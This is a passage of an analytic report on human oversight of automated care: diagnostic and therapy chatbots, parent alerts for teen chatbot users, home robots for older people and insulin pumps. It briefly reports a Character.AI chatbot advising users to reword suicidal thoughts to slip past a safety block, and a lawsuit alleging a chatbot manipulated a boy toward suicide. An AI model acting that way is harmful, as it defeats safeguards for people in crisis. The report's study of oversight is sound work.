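The study included only adults whose main language was English and whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. It excluded patients known to be pregnant and anyone who had booked about a mental health problem. These exclusions were sensible for a first trial, but they removed many of the people the team had written the stop criteria for. Someone in a mental health crisis is much more likely to pose a risk to themselves or become distressed than someone with an ordinary urgent care complaint. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show how AMIE handles a real emergency.

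The patient who wanted to talk about mental health and the patient with the pregnancy-related concern had both booked under other complaints. A clinic therefore cannot rely on bookings to keep such conversations away from a chatbot, which is a good reason to have a person watch.

Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was there. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this probably discouraged adversarial prompting, such as confronting AMIE with claims from the internet, which can make a language model's advice less safe. The doctor's presence could also have made patients less willing to mention something embarrassing. Patients using a chatbot alone might do both more freely.

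### The case for watching live

Brodeur and colleagues defend their design as deliberately conservative. Several earlier systems only collected information or gave general advice, but AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, so a mistake could frighten or falsely reassure someone before they had seen a doctor. The researchers accept that assigning a physician to every conversation takes a lot of resources, but propose the method as a gold standard for supervising what language models tell patients.

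Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) compare the arrangement to medical training, in which junior doctors see patients under close supervision, in Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. They describe live watching as one approach among others and mention that Google has also explored having a physician review simulated consultations afterwards.

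The comparison with trainees is a fair defence of supervising the first hundred conversations. It is harder to apply to routine care, because a physician who reads an entire history as the patient types it could have spent that time taking the history. The physician would also find it difficult to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful chats. But having no stops in 100 conversations is a clearer reason to run a larger supervised trial than to remove the supervisor.

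Leaving the checking to the doctor at the appointment would have been unreliable in this study. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. The debrief did not depend on anyone having time to read either one later.

### When a person reads the message

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a medical chat service where a chatbot called Mo answers patients under the supervision of general practitioners (GPs). Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) report in *Conversational Medical AI* that a GP must rate every message from Mo within 15 minutes. The GP can stop Mo at any time, and Mo never resumes a conversation after a stop. The GP can also hide a message, but then has to take over the discussion. At the end, the GP reviews the whole exchange and checks in with the patient. Other medical chatbots save staff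 time by having a person review conversations later, or review only some of them.

Over three weeks in autumn 2024, patients completed 298 conversations with Mo. GPs rated 45 of its 1,265 messages as poor and hid three others. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. GPs also found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, but rated no conversation dangerous overall.

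Mo typically replied in about 12 seconds and patients in about a minute, and Mo sent only around four messages per conversation, so a conversation could be over in five or six minutes. A GP who took the full 15 minutes the rule allowed would be reading the first message after the last one had gone out. Being able to stop Mo would then make little difference, and most of the protection would come from the check-in at the end. GPs may well have been much faster than the rule required, but the rule alone does not guarantee live supervision.

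Intervention latency is the time from the start of a problem until the supervisor's intervention takes effect on the recipient. Hiding a message does not undo its effect on the patient, so the latency continues until the GP has corrected what the message led the patient to believe.

Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, also relied on correction after the event. In its 2025 trial, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder used it, and staff checked every response after it was sent. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a post on the research blog The Mental Elf, reports that staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* gives the same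 counts, with suicidal thoughts as an example of a safety concern and medical advice as an example of an inappropriate response.

Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,500 in total, so the 28 staff interventions amounted to roughly one per thousand messages. There was about one safety intervention for every seven participants, though some people may have needed more than one. A manager responsible for the participants would therefore have had good reason to keep a supervisor reading the messages, even though almost all of them would have been uneventful. The Therabot figures also show that AMIE's count of zero is weak evidence about patients who come for help with their mental health.

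Hippocratic AI, an American company, uses software to decide when a person needs to get involved. Its system, Polaris, phones patients about matters such as medicines and test results, but does not diagnose. The paper *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a main language model that talks to the patient while specialist models check particular subjects. One of these, the "Human Intervention Specialist", decides whether to transfer the call to a human nurse. A systolic blood pressure of 190, for instance, would prompt it to consider a transfer. If the patient reported a reading of 500, which is impossible, the system would first ask whether they had made a mistake.

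*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin et al., 2026) reports that Polaris was escalating 0.77% of connected calls by August 2025, down from 3.4% in June. Escalated calls were either transferred to a person immediately or reviewed within 24 hours. Immediate transfers were needed in 0.26% of calls, so for about two-thirds of escalated calls, a person might not review the call until the next day.

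The company says the fall reflects fewer unnecessary transfers, which could overwhelm staff. It also reports that the escalation model's error rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07% and that none of the errors caused harm. These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate, because so few calls need a person. If 0.77% of calls required escalation, a system that never escalated would have an error rate of only 0.77%. It would be more useful to know how many of the patients who needed a nurse were not referred to one, as a percentage.

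| System | When a person sees the conversation | What the person can do | Reported interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | As the patient reads it | Stop the chat, speak to the patient, correct errors afterwards | No stops and 3 remarks in 100 completed conversations |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each message | Stop Mo, hide a message, take over | 3 of 1,265 messages hidden |
| Therabot | After each response | Call or text the participant | 15 for safety and 13 corrections among 106 participants |
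| Polaris | When software escalates the call, either at once or within 24 hours | Take over the call or review it later | 0.26% of calls transferred at once, 0.77% escalated in total |

The intervention counts don't show which systems were safer, because the systems had different patients and tasks, and stopping a chat, hiding a message and transferring a call are different kinds of intervention.

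All four have more human involvement than is usual in mental health research. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found only a few chatbots with continuing human oversight. In one of them, VCounselor, trained counsellors supervised the chatbot's responses in real time. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

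### Alerts to parents

Usually nobody reads along when teenagers use consumer chatbots. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous chats if their account is linked to the teenager's. Unlike a physician who shares the screen, the parent learns of a problem only if software detects it, and then has to find the child and work out what happened.

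In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the child safety group Common Sense Media, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. The system produced two alerts across 450 safety prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process.

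This zero is much more informative than AMIE's, despite the smaller sample, because the testers had planted the danger themselves. If alerts worked just a quarter of the time, the chance of getting none from twelve independent accounts would be about 3%. But the accounts may not have been independent, because a single fault affecting new accounts could have blocked every alert. In that case older accounts might work better, but a parent who had just linked an account because they were worried might still get no alerts.

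An alert must also be seen in time. Software has to flag the conversation, a human reviewer may have to check it, and the parent has to notice the alert. A parent who is asleep may not see it until morning, however quickly the company sends it. The number of alerts therefore measures only part of the protection, and companies should also publish how long after a worrying message the alert reaches the parent's phone.

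Human review adds to the delay but can prevent many false alarms. In a chatbot pilot for adults, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one automatic alert. A clinician reviewed all the alerts and found none serious enough for a phone call. The researchers had deliberately made the detector very sensitive and had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so false alarms were likely. Sending such alerts straight to parents would frighten many families needlessly and might teach teenagers to keep quiet. It could also endanger children with abusive parents, an example of the backfiring protective measures that Rogers and colleagues describe in their account of vulnerability.

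Sometimes parents learn of a problem only after the company has acted. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI said in July 2026 it would notify parents with linked accounts when it banned a teenager for breaking its rules on violence. A ban stops the conversation, but a teenager who was confiding in the chatbot may then have nobody to talk to until the parent reads the notification.

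### Stopping the software without abandoning the person

Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the Therabot project, thinks that cutting off someone in crisis can lead to serious harm. He tells Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that he would much rather people kept talking to something they are already willing to use. When Therabot's software detects a possible crisis, it shows a flashing button that connects the person directly to emergency services or a crisis line. A staff member calls or texts the person. Therabot continues the conversation in the meantime, even if the person refuses further help and won't answer the phone.

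A hard stop can also do harm when there is no crisis. Jacobson says the detector sometimes reacts to people who mention thoughts of death but do not intend to act on them. If the chat ends whenever someone raises the subject, they may learn not to raise it again.

Hepburn found an example of this problem in mid-2025 on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personalities. The service had introduced stricter safeguards after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Certain words stopped the conversation and brought up a help button, and the user could continue only by avoiding those words. One of the chatbots advised users to rephrase their thoughts to avoid triggering the block. When Hepburn wrote about feeling overwhelmed and having thoughts of "not wanting to be here", without using a blocked word, the safeguard did not respond. By interrupting people who write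 plainly, a rule like this encourages them to use the indirect wording that it misses.

There is also a strong argument for stopping the chatbot. The lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot emotionally manipulated the boy and encouraged him to kill himself. If the chatbot's words are the danger, letting it continue is the worst option. Therabot's staff also had to correct its responses 13 times, so even a chatbot designed for therapy cannot be trusted to handle a crisis alone. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that generative AI can become dangerous to users in crisis without clinician oversight.

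These positions are easier to reconcile if stopping the software and ending the contact are separate decisions. A chatbot can interrupt the normal conversation in an emergency, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and stay connected. AMIE's supervisors had a better option because they were already on a video call with the patient, so they could stop the chatbot, turn on the microphone and start talking. When the software stops, a distressed person should be connected to a human whenever possible, or at least see a screen that offers a way to reach one.

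### What a handover needs

A chatbot can hand a patient over to a human only if someone is available to take over. Alan's chatbot, Mo, worked only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., when Alan's doctors were also on duty (their hours were 7 a.m. to midnight). In psychological emergencies, Mo switched itself off and left the patient to a human from the start. A chatbot that runs all night needs staff on duty all night to respond to the crises it detects.

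The person taking over must be able to reach the patient and know what has happened so far. Mo's GPs could read the whole exchange and contact the patient directly in an emergency. Somebody also has to know where the patient is in case an ambulance is needed. In the AMIE study, one patient's telehealth appointment could not go ahead because she was outside Massachusetts, which shows that a clinic cannot assume its patients are at home. It is far easier to ask for a location and an emergency contact at the start of a chat than during a crisis.

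The patient should also know who is speaking. Alan gave messages from Mo and from doctors different colours, and Mo never resumes after a stop, so the two can't take turns giving advice. Therabot, however, is designed to keep talking while staff try to make contact. That avoids leaving the person alone, but staff may have to deal with something Therabot wrote while they were dialling. A reasonable compromise would be for the chatbot only to keep the person company and repeat how to get urgent help until a human reaches them, and then stop.

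Sending a phone number or leaving a voicemail does not complete a handover. The person may be too distressed to dial, or may not answer an unknown caller. Staff need to know in advance how many times to try to reach the person and when to contact emergency services without the person's agreement. AMIE's supervisors had safety plans for each stop criterion, but they never stopped a chat, so the study could not show how well those plans work.

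## Robots in older people's homes: remote supervision and what failed

Someone who supervises a home robot from another building has a much narrower view than a doctor who reads along with a chat and sees the same words as the patient. The remote supervisor also cannot walk over and pull the robot out of a corner. The older person often lives alone, so they may be the first to notice a fault and the only one there to deal with it.

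MoveCare, a European research project, tested remotely supervised robots in older people's apartments in Milan and in Badajoz in western Spain. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) covers ten users, aged 75 on average, who had robots for a total of 132 weeks in 2019 and 2020. An earlier project paper gives totals of 13 robots and more than 180 weeks, but the numbers below come from the 2022 journal article, which lists failures home by home.

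Everyone in the study lived alone and had no cognitive impairment, and their homes had no pets, rugs or stairs. These were favourable conditions, so a robot in an ordinary home would probably fail more often.

### What the supervisor could see

The robot, Giraff-X, moved on wheels and showed a friendly face on a screen. Two to five times a day it left its charging dock and looked for its user, to deliver a reminder, ask a question meant to check the user's mental state, or ask them to step on a scale. The system used motion sensors to help estimate which room the person was in, and microphones around the apartment to detect calls for help. Cloud software controlled when the robot went out. It was supposed to keep the robot parked at night and when nobody was home, unless it detected a call for help.

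Technicians and caregivers could follow the robot on a web page that showed its position on a map of the apartment, its battery level and destination, the state of every sensor, and the room where the user probably was. They could check several homes at once or replay past events at up to twenty times normal speed. The contractors who ran the Spanish part of the trial had not built the system and had attended only a couple of briefings, so they used the page to learn how the robot behaved as well as to supervise it.

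A caregiver could also drive the robot remotely, but only after requesting and receiving the user's permission. This protects the user's privacy, but a daughter worried because her father isn't answering may be unable to send the robot to look for him.

The users could disable the whole system themselves with a wireless button. An emergency stop on the robot cut the power to its motors so that the user could push it by hand. Users could also ask a technician to turn the robot off remotely, for example before a holiday.

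The web page displayed the data without analysing it, so the supervisors learned of a problem only if somebody was looking at the page or the user got in touch. Luperto and colleagues leave detecting anomalies automatically to future work. Watching constantly would have been tedious, because the average robot moved for only about half an hour a day and sat on its dock for 98% of the time. The supervisors could find out precisely what a robot had done, but they often did so only after its user had complained.

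### Explaining the robot to the person who lives with it

Many complaints had harmless causes. A 75-year-old man in Milan reported that his robot was motionless in the middle of the room. The technicians saw from the data that the robot was working properly. The man was standing in its path to keep an eye on it, so it was waiting for him to move. Several other users had the same problem and learned to step aside once they understood it.

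The same man later reported that the robot was moving around while he was out. The replay showed that it had stayed still during his absence. When he came home after a day away, his return prompted the system to send the robot to him, but he left again almost at once. The system cancelled the task, and he saw the robot moving when he came back a few minutes later. Without the replay, the technicians could only have guessed at this explanation, and he would have had little reason to believe them.

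Some complaints concerned tasks that the robot had carried out as planned, so a supervisor who looked only for technical faults would have missed the problems. The robot asked people to weigh themselves in their pyjamas before breakfast, although some had already dressed and eaten. To get people talking, it also asked random questions, such as what their neighbour on the bus had been wearing. Users reported that the robot "had gone insane". The project simplified the weighing request and dropped the questions.

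Luperto and colleagues conclude that remote supervision made people more willing to accept the robot. But the study had no comparison group without remote supervision, and the results leave out four of the 14 original participants. Users gave a median score of 5 out of 5 for feeling safe while the robot moved, and a lower median score of 3 when asked whether its presence helped them manage emergencies with less anxiety.

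Trials of Hobbit, a one-armed robot meant to prevent and detect falls, offer some support for the value of explanations. In 2015, Hobbit robots spent about three weeks in each of 18 homes in Austria, Greece and Sweden. *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, by Vincze and Bajones, reports that only one user stopped the trial. That user no longer felt safe after the robot twice moved out of its dock without explanation. Another user said, "I do not always understand what it is doing."

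Hobbit's users could phone a researcher at any hour, but the project had no monitoring page like MoveCare's. One withdrawal is too little evidence that such a page would have kept the user in the study. Still, the man in Milan had a much worse experience with his robot, described below, and stayed in the study after the technicians explained what had happened.

### When the robot gets stuck

When Giraff-X could not complete a task, it reported the likely cause and went back to its dock. If it failed to dock three times, it asked the user aloud to clear the way, push it to the dock or contact a technician. If nobody responded, it kept trying until its battery fell below 10%, then shut down. This fallback protects the battery and prevents further movement, but it leaves the user without a robot until somebody notices.

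The ten robots lost track of their position 455 times, about once every 30 metres or roughly once per hour of movement. Luperto and colleagues say that the robots usually failed to recover on their own and had to ask the user for help. If they asked for help even half the time, each user had to help nearly twice a week.

These failures were much more common in some homes than in others. One robot in Spain lost track of its position 13 times in ten weeks, while another did so 79 times in twelve weeks. The second robot's dock was in a dining room where the many chair legs made navigation difficult. A technician who noticed this pattern early might have prevented many of the failures by moving the dock.

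A care facility has more people around to help than a private home does. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that guided visitors, gave residents information and assisted with walking therapy in a large facility for older people in Vienna. The team measured how long the robot ran before it failed and could not recover, or needed help that only an expert could give. The longest run was seven days in 2014 and fifteen days in 2015. The average run rose from about 28 hours to five and a half days, mainly because the team made the software more robust.

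These runs still involved a lot of human help. In 2015, the Vienna robot and a similar one in a British office made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures. Of these, 900 succeeded, meaning the robot did not fail again within a minute or a metre of travel. In 177 of those, something had pressed the robot's bumper, which cut off its motors, and the robot had to ask someone nearby to push it clear.

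A push from a passer-by did not count as ending a run, because it took no expertise. The robot therefore ran for fifteen days without an engineer, but it may have needed help from staff, visitors or residents many times.

When a robot gets stuck in a private home, the only person there to free it is the person it is supposed to be helping. Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that all of Hobbit's users were at least 75 and had moderate or severe difficulties with mobility, sight or hearing. All had fallen in the previous two years or were worried about falling. Asking such a user to move a chair or push the robot could cause a fall, which Hobbit was built to prevent. A home robot that regularly gets stuck needs a neighbour or carer who has agreed to come and free it.

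### A call for help at midnight

MoveCare's worst reported incident happened to the man in Milan near the start of the trial. At midnight, a microphone mistakenly detected a call for help. The robot was allowed to move at night in an emergency, so it set off to find him and confirm that he had called. He was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. After searching for about half an hour, the robot got stuck in another room behind a half-closed door and asked aloud for help.

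This woke the man, who found the robot, cancelled the task and went back to bed, leaving it where it was. Two hours later its battery was nearly empty and it requested help again. He got up and returned it to its dock. In the morning he contacted the technicians, who replayed the night's events, explained them to him and worked on a fix.

The designers had separately tested how the robot responded to a false call, to a user it could not reach and to night-time, but never all three together. Their trial in a Milan apartment had packed about a month's worth of tasks into nine days, which made it a poor substitute for a month of ordinary nights. During the trial, the robot failed to dock 22 times, and three of the 116 tasks failed so badly that someone had to recover it by hand.

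The call was a false alarm, but the closed bedroom door could also have caused the system to miss a real emergency. In MoveCare's emergency procedure, the robot finds the user and confirms the request before a phone call alerts a caregiver. A man lying injured behind that door could have waited half an hour while the robot searched the other rooms, and Luperto and colleagues mention no call to a caregiver at the end of the search.

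The robots also failed to find their users in 24% of ordinary searches. The rate in emergencies could differ, because some of these users may have gone out. But the robots were barred from bathrooms, where people often fall, for privacy and safety. It would be safer to phone a caregiver as soon as the microphone detects a call for help, and let the robot search while the caregiver tries to reach the person. The drawback is that the caregiver would get more false alarms.

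The Hobbit robots often raised false alarms. In the 16 households that Bajones analysed, the robots triggered 555 emergency calls and the users triggered 94. None of the trials involved a real emergency, so each robot raised an average of about 35 false alarms in three weeks, or more than one a day. Many came from the fall detector, and others came from the fitness programme, when the software mistook an exercise for the emergency gesture. An alarm could also shut down a game the user was playing.

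Bajones does not say how many of these alarms reached a relative. The trials also cannot show whether the robot would have recognised a real fall, because nobody fell while it was watching. One user doubted that the robot would be much use after a fall: "I wouldn't be able to press the red SOS-button."

### Help that never arrived

Unlike a false alarm, a reminder that the robot fails to deliver may go unnoticed, especially if the user has forgotten the appointment. Bajones's figures suggest that this kind of failure was common. His team judged how well each function worked on each of the 268 days when the robots were in use, based on checks during visits, notes on users' phone calls and the robots' logs.

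| Hobbit function | Days working fully | Days working partly | Days not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | 208 | 39 | 21 |
| Telephone | 189 | 38 | 41 |
| Go to a place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

The emergency function worked fully on only 58% of these days. Users whose robot had just raised a false alarm might reasonably have thought it was too sensitive, without suspecting that it might be unavailable the next day. Even the command to stop the robot failed completely on 21 days. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, a user who relied on that command had no causal power on those days, however closely they watched.

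Success rates for single actions can make a robot seem more dependable than it is in daily use. Vincze and Bajones report that Hobbit's navigation succeeded 98% of the time and that users found this acceptable. At that rate, a robot that makes ten trips a day would fail at least once on about 18% of days, assuming failures are independent.

MoveCare's success rate also depends on which tasks are counted. Luperto and colleagues report that 86% of the main tasks succeeded, which is 1,130 of the 1,307 that the robots attempted or could have finished. The system had requested 1,539, so only 73% of the planned tasks succeeded. The 232 tasks left out of the 86% figure were cancelled or never started, for instance because the user was out or the system was offline. Luperto and colleagues count these as good outcomes because the robot recognised that it could not succeed and the software rescheduled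 the task. Counting them this way is fair for a memory question, but not for a reminder about something the user has to do that day.

Three MoveCare robots also needed replacing after faults in their motor control boards and batteries. Each repair or replacement took about two weeks, and Luperto and colleagues left this time out of the 132 weeks. Someone who had come to rely on the robot would have been without it during that time, so a commercial service would need spare robots or another way to provide the same help.

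Internet problems led to two of the four exclusions from MoveCare's results. One participant in Spain dropped out after reporting that the system was not working properly, and the team only later discovered that a poor connection had caused the problem. Another stayed in the study despite similar trouble, but the robot could hardly move for almost the whole period. In the other two cases, a 92-year-old man kept the system switched off throughout, and the managers of an assisted living facility turned off the robot because of the COVID-19 lockdown.

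Leaving these people out makes sense for measuring how well a working robot performs, but the two failed connections are among the most important results for a family deciding whether to rely on one. Remote supervision depends on the same connection as the robot's other services, so a bad connection can disable the robot and, at the same time, keep the supervisor from seeing the problem.

### Who noticed, and what it did to the person

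The table lists the failures from the three projects documented in the most detail. The STRANDS entry covers both the care facility and the office.

| What failed | Who or what detected it | Time to recovery | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveCare: false call for help at midnight, then a stuck robot | The user, when the robot woke him | About two and a half hours | Woken twice and felt less safe |
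| MoveCare: robot lost its position 455 times | The robot | Not reported | The user often had to help |
| MoveCare: robot lost contact with its dock and shut down in the dark | The user, on returning home | Unknown, possibly days | Feared that it had been moving in her absence |
| MoveCare: motor control board and battery faults in three robots | Not reported | About two weeks each | No working robot |
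| MoveCare: poor internet in two homes | One user reported a fault and the team later found the cause | Never fully fixed | One person dropped out and the other had a robot that could rarely move |
| Hobbit: 555 false emergency calls | Researchers counted them in the logs | Not reported | Alarms could interrupt other activities |
| Hobbit: reminders worked fully on 18 of 268 days | Visits, users' calls and logs | Not reported | Missed or unreliable reminders |
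| Hobbit: software waited for a message that had got lost | Researchers reading the logs | Not reported | The robot did not carry on with its task |
| Hobbit: robot twice left its dock without explanation | The user | The user ended the trial | No longer felt safe |
| STRANDS: pressed bumper cut off the motors | The robot | Not reported | People nearby had to push it |

The users mostly noticed things the robot did, such as talking at night or moving unexpectedly, and were less able to notice when it failed to do something. A remote supervisor could catch such failures by checking each day that every planned reminder had arrived and every emergency microphone was working. This would take a few minutes and be a better use of time than watching a parked robot on a map.

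The harm in these records is mainly broken sleep, worry and a weaker sense of safety at home. Luperto and colleagues report that their robots never collided with a user or damaged furniture in ten homes, which is encouraging and probably due largely to slow, cautious driving. The robots often stopped and requested help where a less cautious robot might have squeezed past a chair. This meant users had to deal with stuck robots more often, but they seem to have been happy to do so.

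Hobbit may have made some people more anxious, but the evidence is weak. Seven of the 16 users were more worried about falling after the trial than before it and three were less worried, a change that was not statistically significant overall. On a questionnaire about attitudes to robots, users became significantly more negative about emotions in interactions with them. Bajones takes this as a sign that the trial caused insecurity and anxiety, though someone can dislike the idea of an emotional robot without feeling anxious. The trial also had no comparison group.

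Most of the other failures left someone without help they had been promised. A missed reminder to exercise is unimportant, and so is a missed emergency call if the person also wears an alarm pendant and remembers to press it. The danger grows if a family cancels the pendant or visits less often because the robot is there. These trials were too short and too closely supported to show how often families would do either.

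### What the trial reports leave out

The man in Milan got up twice in the night to deal with a robot. He could have tripped over it or lost his balance while moving it, but he didn't, so the incident counts as a disturbed night. An aviation reporting system would record this separately as a near miss. In a home trial, a near miss usually enters the record only if the user thinks it worth mentioning or a researcher happens to find it in the logs.

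Users may not report a robot's failures. Bajones notes that older people in technology studies tend to praise the developers and blame themselves when something goes wrong. Some of Hobbit's users did not know whether they had made a mistake or the robot had malfunctioned. Logs don't always make up for missing reports, because the Hobbit team had more trouble recovering valid data later in the trials.

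The accounts of Hobbit and MoveCare also don't give the number of calls or visits it took to keep the robots running. The Hobbit team answered phone calls and sent technicians when a fault was too complicated to fix remotely. MoveCare's technicians solved most problems remotely, which became essential when the lockdown stopped home visits. A care provider would need those numbers to decide how many staff to employ, and to tell a robot that needs help every other day from one that runs for a month without it.

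STRANDS comes closest to solving this, because it counts a run as over when the robot needs unplanned expert help. Seven runs ended in 2015 across the care facility and the office: two because of bugs in the project's own software, four because of other hardware or software faults, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. But the measure does not show whether the robot was doing its job well, or how long residents waited for it to return.

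A more useful record would show when each failure began, when someone noticed it, what they did and when the person had working help again. MoveCare's system already stored most of this data, but it lacked a note from the technician or caregiver each time they intervened. These notes would be easy to collect, though they might make the robot look less autonomous than its developers would like.

### Driving the robot from somewhere else

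If a robot is stuck or an older person has called for help, a supervisor may want to take over the driving. Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, tested how well people can do this. Twenty volunteers acted as caregivers and, from another room, drove a modified Giraff robot around a mock apartment in Sweden. Pepper, a humanoid robot, stood in for the older person.

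The volunteers tried two ways of driving. In the first, they steered with the mouse and the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the second, they clicked on a map and the robot found its own way, but they could take over the steering at any time. An easy task was to find the resident, exchange a few words and return to the dock. A harder one included checking the front door, the kitchen tap and the floor, where the researchers had placed objects that could cause a fall.

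Only about half the volunteers completed every part of the harder task. Eight of the twenty noticed the fall hazard when they steered the robot themselves, and nine noticed it when the robot could drive itself. Automatic driving made almost no difference to how many people noticed the hazard, even though it could have freed them to look around.

Steering was not reliable either. Three volunteers hit something during the easy task and four during the harder one. The robot also occasionally hit things when it drove itself, because its laser scanner could detect obstacles at only one height. In the easy task, one volunteer using automatic driving missed the resident.

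Twelve volunteers switched from automatic driving to steering the robot themselves, sometimes because it had got stuck and sometimes because they did not understand what it was doing or were afraid it would hit something. So a remote supervisor has to be able to steer well even if the robot normally drives itself, and may have to steer in the most awkward spots. Someone who takes over only once a month will have little chance to practise.

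These volunteers were 29 years old on average, and most had a technical background. A professional carer who knows the apartment might be quicker to spot a rug that has moved. But a real emergency would probably be harder, because the volunteers knew they were looking for hazards, had only one robot to deal with and had no frightened person calling from the next room.

Companies have since begun to offer humanoid robots for the home that a remote operator can control when the software cannot manage a chore. The operator has to judge the robot's grip and reach as well as its route, and a mistake could drop a pan or pull someone's arm. The mock apartment results are a reason for caution, because people missed objects on the floor even when they only had to drive and look.

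Losing the connection is also more serious for a humanoid. When a volunteer in the Swedish study released the mouse button, the robot slowed to a halt, which is a reasonable fallback for a machine on wheels. A humanoid might be holding a cup of hot tea or steadying someone getting out of a chair when the connection drops. It would need to put down the tea or keep supporting the person on its own. Buyers should ask to see it do this with the internet switched off, because poor connections caused much simpler robots to fail in two of MoveCare's 14 homes.

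## Alarms that call a parent or nurse

MoveCare's technicians could open a web page and check on a robot at any time. The parent of a young child with type 1 diabetes supervises a pump that may change the insulin dose every few minutes, day and night. Nobody can watch a pump continuously, so the parent relies on an alarm while at work or asleep, and the alarm limits how well the parent can supervise.

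### What the pump does by itself

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sensor, algorithm and pump in an automated insulin delivery system work together. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin every one to five minutes. The algorithm, which runs on the pump or a phone, predicts the child's glucose over the coming hours. It then gives more insulin if glucose is rising, and less or none if it is falling. Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning somebody still has to count and enter the carbohydrates in each meal, which involves guessing when a toddler may refuse half the food.

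Parents and clinicians restrict the algorithm through its settings, such as the target glucose level and how long it treats a dose as active. A shorter time lets it give more insulin sooner. Some systems also limit how long the algorithm can withhold insulin, and sound an alarm at the limit.

If the sensor data are missing or doubtful, the system may leave automatic mode and work as an ordinary pump. According to a recall notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a Tandem pump with its automation turned off delivers insulin on a programmed profile and no longer adjusts it. The child still gets insulin, but a person has to notice if the preset rate is wrong.

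A parent who is away from the child can follow the child's glucose on a phone app such as Dexcom Follow. The readings usually travel from the sensor to the child's phone, then through the company's servers to the parent's phone. A mother at work may learn within minutes that her son's glucose is low, but she has to reach the school nurse to get him some juice.

She also has to work out what kind of alarm it is. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) lists alarms for low or high glucose, predicted lows and rapid changes, and also for expired sensors, weak signals, the end of automatic mode and a nearly empty insulin reservoir.

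### Trials in young children

*A Randomized Closed-loop Trial in Very Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Ware, Allen and colleagues, 2022) tested automated insulin delivery in 74 children aged one to seven. Each child was due to spend 16 weeks with the automation and 16 weeks with only a pump and sensor, in random order. Glucose stayed within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 71.6% of the time with automation and 62.9% without it, a gain of about two hours a day. The gain was largest at night, when the figures were 82% and 66%. Total time below 70 mg/dL was about the same with and without automation.

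The automation was active 95% of the time for the typical child, which left more than an hour a day when it was off. Families contacted the research teams outside the scheduled calls more often during the automated period, 178 times compared with 119.

The LENNY trial, reported by Battelino, Kuusela and colleagues (2025) in *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years*, compared automatic mode with a tougher alternative, a manual mode that could still suspend insulin before a predicted low. Its 98 children used the same pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, for 12 weeks in each mode. Time in range was 68.3% in automatic mode and 58.3% in manual mode. No child had a severe low. One child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin, while in automatic mode, but the researchers classed this as unrelated to the device. Medtronic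 paid for the trial, though its result is in line with the other trials that Edris and colleagues reviewed, which found gains of 8.7 to 12.4 percentage points.

So the improvement in everyday glucose control is well established, but the trials provide much less evidence about rare emergencies. By the calculation used earlier for AMIE's 100 conversations, the true rate of severe lows could be about 3% of children every 12 weeks, even though none of the 98 children had one. Dovc, Tuomaala and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children*, followed 95 of the LENNY children for several more months. The automation was active on average between 95.5% and 98% of the time, and one child had two severe lows.

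Ware and colleagues recorded one episode of severe low blood glucose during automated insulin delivery. The parents had set the child's overnight target to 80 mg/dL without consulting the clinic. In the LENNY follow-up, the lowest target in use was 100 mg/dL. One night the low-glucose alarm sounded every five minutes for three hours. The parents acknowledged the alarms but did not treat the low glucose, and the child had a seizure.

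Ware and colleagues do not explain why the parents did nothing. The child's glucose was below 70 for 15% of the time, more than three and a half hours a day. The parents had therefore probably heard that alarm many times without anything terrible happening, which can make even an accurate alarm seem less urgent.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Many alarms are not accurate, and this is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of nights on which a child has a dangerous low, *s* the chance that the alarm sounds on such a night, and *f* the chance that it sounds on a night without one. Then:

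Share of alarms that are true = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

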